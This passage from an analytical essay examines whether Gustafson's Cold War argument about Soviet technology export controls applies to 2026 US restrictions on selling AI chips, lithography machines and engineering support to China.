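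The two estimates cover different things, and one field can advance while the average does not. It is also unclear what a "lead" in microelectronics measured. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export-control effort, estimated that controls had contributed to an electronics lead of only two to five years. That is hard to reconcile with a lead that supposedly fell from ten or twelve years to four or six over the same decade. If the Pentagon's later figure is right, a high-priority industry can learn quickly from foreign equipment. Gustafson had allowed for this, citing Seymour Goodman's prediction that Soviet computer makers would get better at learning from the West in the 1980s.

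The best-known violation of the CoCom rules also fits the exception for military sectors. In 1987 American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers, which made them harder to track. Lind and Mastanduno describe how Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Våpenfabrik, a Norwegian state company, had sold the Soviet Union advanced computer-controlled milling machines, which ended up at a Leningrad shipyard. The buyer was a skilled, high-priority military industry, and the machines were keystone equipment. Toshiba had turned down Soviet requests but changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling similar machines in violation of the rules. The case supports Gustafson's view that controls depend on the cooperation of every capable supplier. It also shows that a single sale could have serious military consequences, even if it fell well short of the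 "doomsday giveaway" he had dismissed.

Lind and Mastanduno cite the economist Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet imports of Western technology in detail. Hanson judged that the CoCom embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development because it helped to delay Soviet progress. This is compatible with Gustafson's position, since he thought controls might delay Soviet military progress, although Hanson is sometimes cited against him. Hanson published his judgment in 1981, so it is a contemporary opinion rather than a later test of the embargo's effects.

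### Separating controls from Soviet inefficiency

It is hard to tell how much of the Soviet lag was due to export controls and how much to the Soviet economy, partly because the controls were strictest for the industries that learned fastest. Western governments restricted technologies with military uses most tightly, and these were the technologies those industries needed. They sold much more freely to industries such as chemicals, which learned slowly. A simple comparison of industries would therefore show better learning under stricter controls, but it would not measure the controls' effect.

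The two causes also reinforced each other. Soviet industry needed foreign equipment because it innovated poorly, so Western refusals to sell mattered more. The refusals made some equipment scarce, and Soviet institutions may then have wasted some of their effort to get it. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the two acquisition programs sometimes pursued the same products, and ministries sent requests through both. The CIA paper includes a former Soviet intelligence officer's account of intense competition between the intelligence services to acquire technology for weapons. This rivalry may have only duplicated work, or it may have given the military a second chance when one service failed. Both the embargo and the Soviet system contributed to any waste that resulted.

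The gap also depended on the West's progress. A Soviet factory could improve every year and still fall further behind if Western companies improved faster.

Soviet records do not settle the matter. The commission filled about a third of its requests each year, wholly or in part, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense took this as a strong sign that Western defenses "do have an effect." But those defenses included counterintelligence and companies' own security as well as export controls. The number of requests was also growing by about 15 percent a year, so some of the unfilled ones may have been new. The Pentagon commissioned a separate study of how much money the acquisitions saved the Soviet Union and how much they cost the West. The National Academies panel and the experts it consulted found the study's method and conclusions unconvincing.

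The panel reported that, by Soviet estimates, about 70 percent of the items acquired in the West between 1976 and 1980 were subject to export controls, and that the share was apparently much the same between 1981 and 1985, when the controls were tighter. This may mean that the tightening made little difference. But the share could also have stayed level if stricter enforcement blocked some purchases while longer control lists covered more of the remaining ones.

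## Does the argument apply to AI chips sold to China?

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of AI chips (processors built to train and run AI models) and the equipment used to make them. Writers who disagree about these controls cite the same Soviet history. Gustafson's report was about the Soviet Union, so any conclusion about AI chips sold to China is an inference from his argument, not his own view.

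### The controls in late 2026

In January 2026 the Commerce Department eased its rules on selling China Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications to sell these chips case by case. Sales of a chip to China may not exceed half of its sales in the United States, and officials presume they will refuse applications for more powerful chips. In November the department closed a gap with the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which requires a license for advanced chips going to a data center, in any country, that will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Other rules restrict chipmaking equipment and, according to *More products and countries added to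 export restrictions on advanced chips*, stop American companies from supporting advanced chipmaking in China.

China limits the trade too. In early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Nvidia then said it had stopped shipping such chips to China, where it had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter, but gave no reason (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is suspended until January 27, 2027 (People's Daily Online, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026).

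### What others have taken from the Soviet case

Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023) cite Gustafson and extend his argument in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, a paper for the Hoover History Lab at Stanford. They note that in 1983, two years after his report, the United States opened exports of advanced technology to China but restricted what the Soviet Union could buy. They argue that a country's rate of innovation depends more on how it organizes its economy than on trade restrictions. In their view, Chinese companies and agencies generally use American technology better than the Soviets did but have similar organizational problems, so broad controls might do little for the United States.

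Levin and colleagues' paper gives less support to opponents of chip controls than this suggests. They treat focused controls on militarily sensitive technology as necessary, and they name computing as an area where the United States most needs to preserve its lead time. They object to long control lists and blanket bans. They also reason that if a system cannot turn Western technology into innovation, restricting the technology will not change how fast it innovates. That reasoning holds for a country that learns almost nothing from the technology it imports, but they rate China as a better learner than the Soviet Union.

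In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno accept this account for the Soviet Union but reject it for China. They argue that the Soviet Union obtained many of the technologies it wanted and fell behind because its economy could not absorb them, whereas Chinese companies are obtaining banned technology and innovating with it. Their main example is Huawei, the telecommunications company that the first Trump administration cut off from American chips. Commentators called the restrictions a lethal blow, but Huawei recovered by developing its own technology, broadening its product range and writing its own operating system.

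A company can recover without its country catching up in chips. Lind and Mastanduno do not claim that China has caught up, and they concede that it may never match the United States. But they argue that the Soviet Union was dangerous even though it trailed for decades, so a lead in the best chips may be worth less than it seems.

### A more skilled receiver

If China absorbs technology well, Gustafson's theorem implies that its engineers gain more from each import, which strengthens the case for export controls. But they also find substitutes sooner, which makes the controls less effective. Gustafson accepted both points for the stronger Soviet industries, where he favored controls but expected them only to delay their progress. His remark that internal obstacles would matter far more than any embargo was about lagging industries, so it is a poor guide to a country whose engineers learn quickly.

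But China's skills are uneven. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reports in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026) that Chinese companies are increasingly competitive in older types of chip and have made advances in the fast memory that large AI models need. The startup Zhipu AI has released a model trained on Chinese chips. But China still depends on foreign companies for advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Its factories make AI chips with older tools, which is very inefficient. Huawei will reportedly produce 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and Bresnick puts their total computing capacity at less than 1 percent of what Huawei's American competitors produce.

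So the theorem predicts different results for different Chinese industries. AI developers, who are already skilled, should get a lot out of imported chips. DeepSeek, which trained a leading model on Nvidia chips and released it in early 2025, fits this prediction. Companies trying to build lithography machines should learn much more slowly from foreign machines. Bresnick describes slow progress, which is consistent with this, but lithography is also among the hardest technologies to master, and the United States and its allies restrict it tightly. As with Soviet industry, it is hard to separate the effect of the controls from that of the receiver's weakness.

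### Using a chip and learning to make one

Gustafson judged a transfer mainly by what the receiver could later do without help. By that standard, selling AI chips transfers little technology, because a company that installs 10,000 H200s learns very little about designing or manufacturing them. It can still train models on them. The Soviet chemical plants were similar in that they raised output without making the industry independent. Gustafson asked whether the seller of such exports wants the buyer to have more of the product. That question is harder to dismiss for compute than for polyester, because companies use compute to develop new technology.

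The difference is sharper when Chinese companies rent chips. According to Bresnick, ByteDance, Alibaba and others train models on advanced American chips in data centers outside China. No equipment enters the country and nobody there learns how to make a chip, so this is barely technology transfer. It would presumably fall near the bottom of the Bucy panel's ranking, with products sold without maintenance data. Yet the Bureau of Industry and Security treated it as a serious matter in its November rule. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau said it was bringing controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments.

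The military can also benefit from imported chips without anyone diverting them. Bresnick reports that DeepSeek's models appear repeatedly in the Chinese military's procurement documents. If a civilian laboratory trains a model on imported chips and the armed forces adopt the model, the chips never leave the civilian data center. Checks against diversion, which was the worry in the Univac case, would not detect this newer kind of transfer.

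Exporting chips has one advantage for the seller over teaching skills, which it cannot take back. Chips lose value as newer ones appear, so a buyer that cannot make its own has to keep buying. If the seller stops supplying them, it can expect the buyer's position to worsen over a few years.

A defender of Gustafson's thesis could reply that a country also has to be able to absorb compute. Levin and colleagues point out that a modern computing facility in 1985 needed hardware, software and communications engineers, data analysts and technical managers, and that finding these people was much harder than buying the machines. Soviet organizations often failed at this stage. Even a good model adds little to an economy until factories, hospitals and offices change how they work to use it.

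China's largest technology companies seem to have the skills to use AI chips, since companies do not usually pay high prices for equipment they cannot use. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times its price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia product that American rules allow, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

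Some of the buying may be stockpiling, however. Galeev and Sastry compare Chinese stockpiling of AI chips with the Soviet misallocation of computers, but stress that China has access to talent. Prices can be high even while some chips sit idle, because a chip in a badly run provincial data center doesn't help a company in Beijing that is short of them. Comparing Chinese and American models would not show how well China uses its chips, since a Chinese laboratory might trail because it has fewer chips or because it uses them less well.

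The military evidence is weaker. Bresnick draws on his center's study of thousands of Chinese procurement documents, with requests ranging from drone swarms to systems that help commanders make decisions. Many are for small sums on short schedules, and Bresnick infers that the military wants to find out quickly and cheaply what works. But the documents do not show that the military got working systems, and officers may not trust such systems or know how to use them. Bresnick also notes that several of these uses, particularly recognizing objects in images, do not necessarily need advanced chips. For those uses, the military's ability to absorb the technology may matter more than any chip embargo. Gustafson's argument therefore applies better to the spread of AI through China's economy and armed forces than to the training of the models.

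### A chip, a lithography machine and an engineer

Under Gustafson's scheme, the answer varies by part of the chip trade. The answers below are inferences from the categories and cost-benefit test he proposed in 1981.

Gustafson's exception for exports that relieve a military bottleneck is more relevant to AI chips than his general lack of concern about hardware. Bresnick considers the chip shortage the most significant threat to China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and cites evidence that the Chinese military is seeking American chips. A finished AI chip does resemble one of Gustafson's low-concern exports, which included general-purpose computers if the supplier had modified them, and the performance limits in the January rule are a modern version of that condition. But he worried less about hardware partly because any copy would be out of date, and a buyer who wants compute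 can use the chip without copying it.

The H200 also does fairly well on Gustafson's test of American dominance, which is whether the buyer could go elsewhere. Chinese alternatives do not yet match its capabilities, and Huawei's output is small. But TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures the chip for Nvidia, so the American position depends on Taiwan's cooperation. Smuggling also weakens the case, and even Bresnick, who favors strict controls, acknowledges that it happens on a large scale.

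Gustafson's scheme would at first put a lithography machine in the low-concern group too, because it is also a finished product and would go to an industry that is weak in lithography. But it is clearly keystone equipment in the National Academies panel's sense. One machine can print circuits for a very large number of chips, so the buyer gains a great deal even if its engineers never learn to build another.

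The United States does not dominate the supply of the most advanced lithography machines. The Dutch company ASML is their only maker, so the United States can withhold them only with Dutch help. Congress has been considering a bipartisan bill, the MATCH Act, to compel that help. The bill would bar ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China and put up to $9 billion of its sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called it "disproportionate and unacceptable," as Faisal reported in *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (2026). Gustafson had warned about the political harm from this kind of pressure after the Carter administration's dispute with Creusot-Loire. Still, a single foreign supplier is easier to bring into an agreement than the many companies that sold chemical plants to the Soviet Union.

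On-site engineering support comes closest to what Gustafson wanted to control. Early in its second term, the Trump administration negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to stop employees of ASML and Tokyo Electron from maintaining their companies' machines in Chinese factories, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. The MATCH Act would go further and end repairs, software updates and training for machines that China already owns.

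Yet Gustafson wanted to control such support because customers learn from it, and much of its value to a Chinese factory is that it keeps the machines running. Withdrawing it would soon reduce output. It would also force Chinese engineers to learn to do the repairs themselves, and skilled ones might manage it. Officials would have to judge whether the engineers are skilled enough, and Gustafson thought they could not reliably make that kind of judgment about individual buyers.

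### Would sales keep China dependent?

Supporters of chip sales argue that the sales keep China reliant on American technology. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, told a podcaster that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country," as Technopolis News reported in *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

The best precedent for the dependence argument is the Soviet chemical industry, which never stopped needing foreign plants. The Ryad computers, which relied on IBM's software, are another. Chinese developers who write programs for Nvidia's chips may find it similarly hard to switch to other chips. Beijing's decision to hold back H200s also supports the argument, because it suggests that officials think imports harm Chinese chipmakers.

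But the same conduct suggests that buyers become dependent only if they allow it. Soviet leaders ordered foreign chemical plants even where their own engineers had a working process, whereas Chinese leaders have tried to get foreign chips without giving up on domestic ones. They recently told data center operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, according to Bresnick, and want companies to use Chinese chips for running models, which is less demanding. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that Beijing was letting in limited numbers of H200s while requiring companies to keep most of their American-licensed allowance outside the mainland. Rationing imports this way lets a government get some of the compute and still protect its own industry.

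Controls could instead speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency. Synthetic diamonds are the clearest Soviet precedent. The Leningrad grinding machines are a weaker one, because the Soviets decided to develop them during détente. Huawei is the obvious modern example, and Lind and Mastanduno think it may have emerged stronger.

Bresnick answers that China's leaders identified chips as a strategic weakness more than a decade ago and have invested heavily in them since. They know that Washington could cut off supplies at any time, so a temporary relaxation of controls does not change their plans. Events in 2026 partly support this. The United States eased its rules in January, and Beijing responded by restricting imports. This is only one episode, and Chinese officials might have invested less without the 2022 controls. But Beijing's response is hard to reconcile with the idea that more American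 sales would now lead China to reduce its efforts to develop its own chips.

The diamond case also shows how long substitution can take, since the Soviet institute took well over a decade to reach mass production. An embargo can make a country more determined to produce something and still leave it short for a long time, so greater Chinese effort does not show that the controls have failed. The delay matters most if the next few years of AI development are unusually important, and least if the United States expects to compete with China on similar terms for decades.

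Sales of chips and chipmaking equipment also affect China's self-sufficiency differently. Selling China chips might take customers from Huawei, though probably few while Chinese producers cannot meet demand. Selling it lithography machines would help Huawei's suppliers make more chips. Someone who wants to keep China dependent therefore has a reason to sell it chips and withhold the machines.
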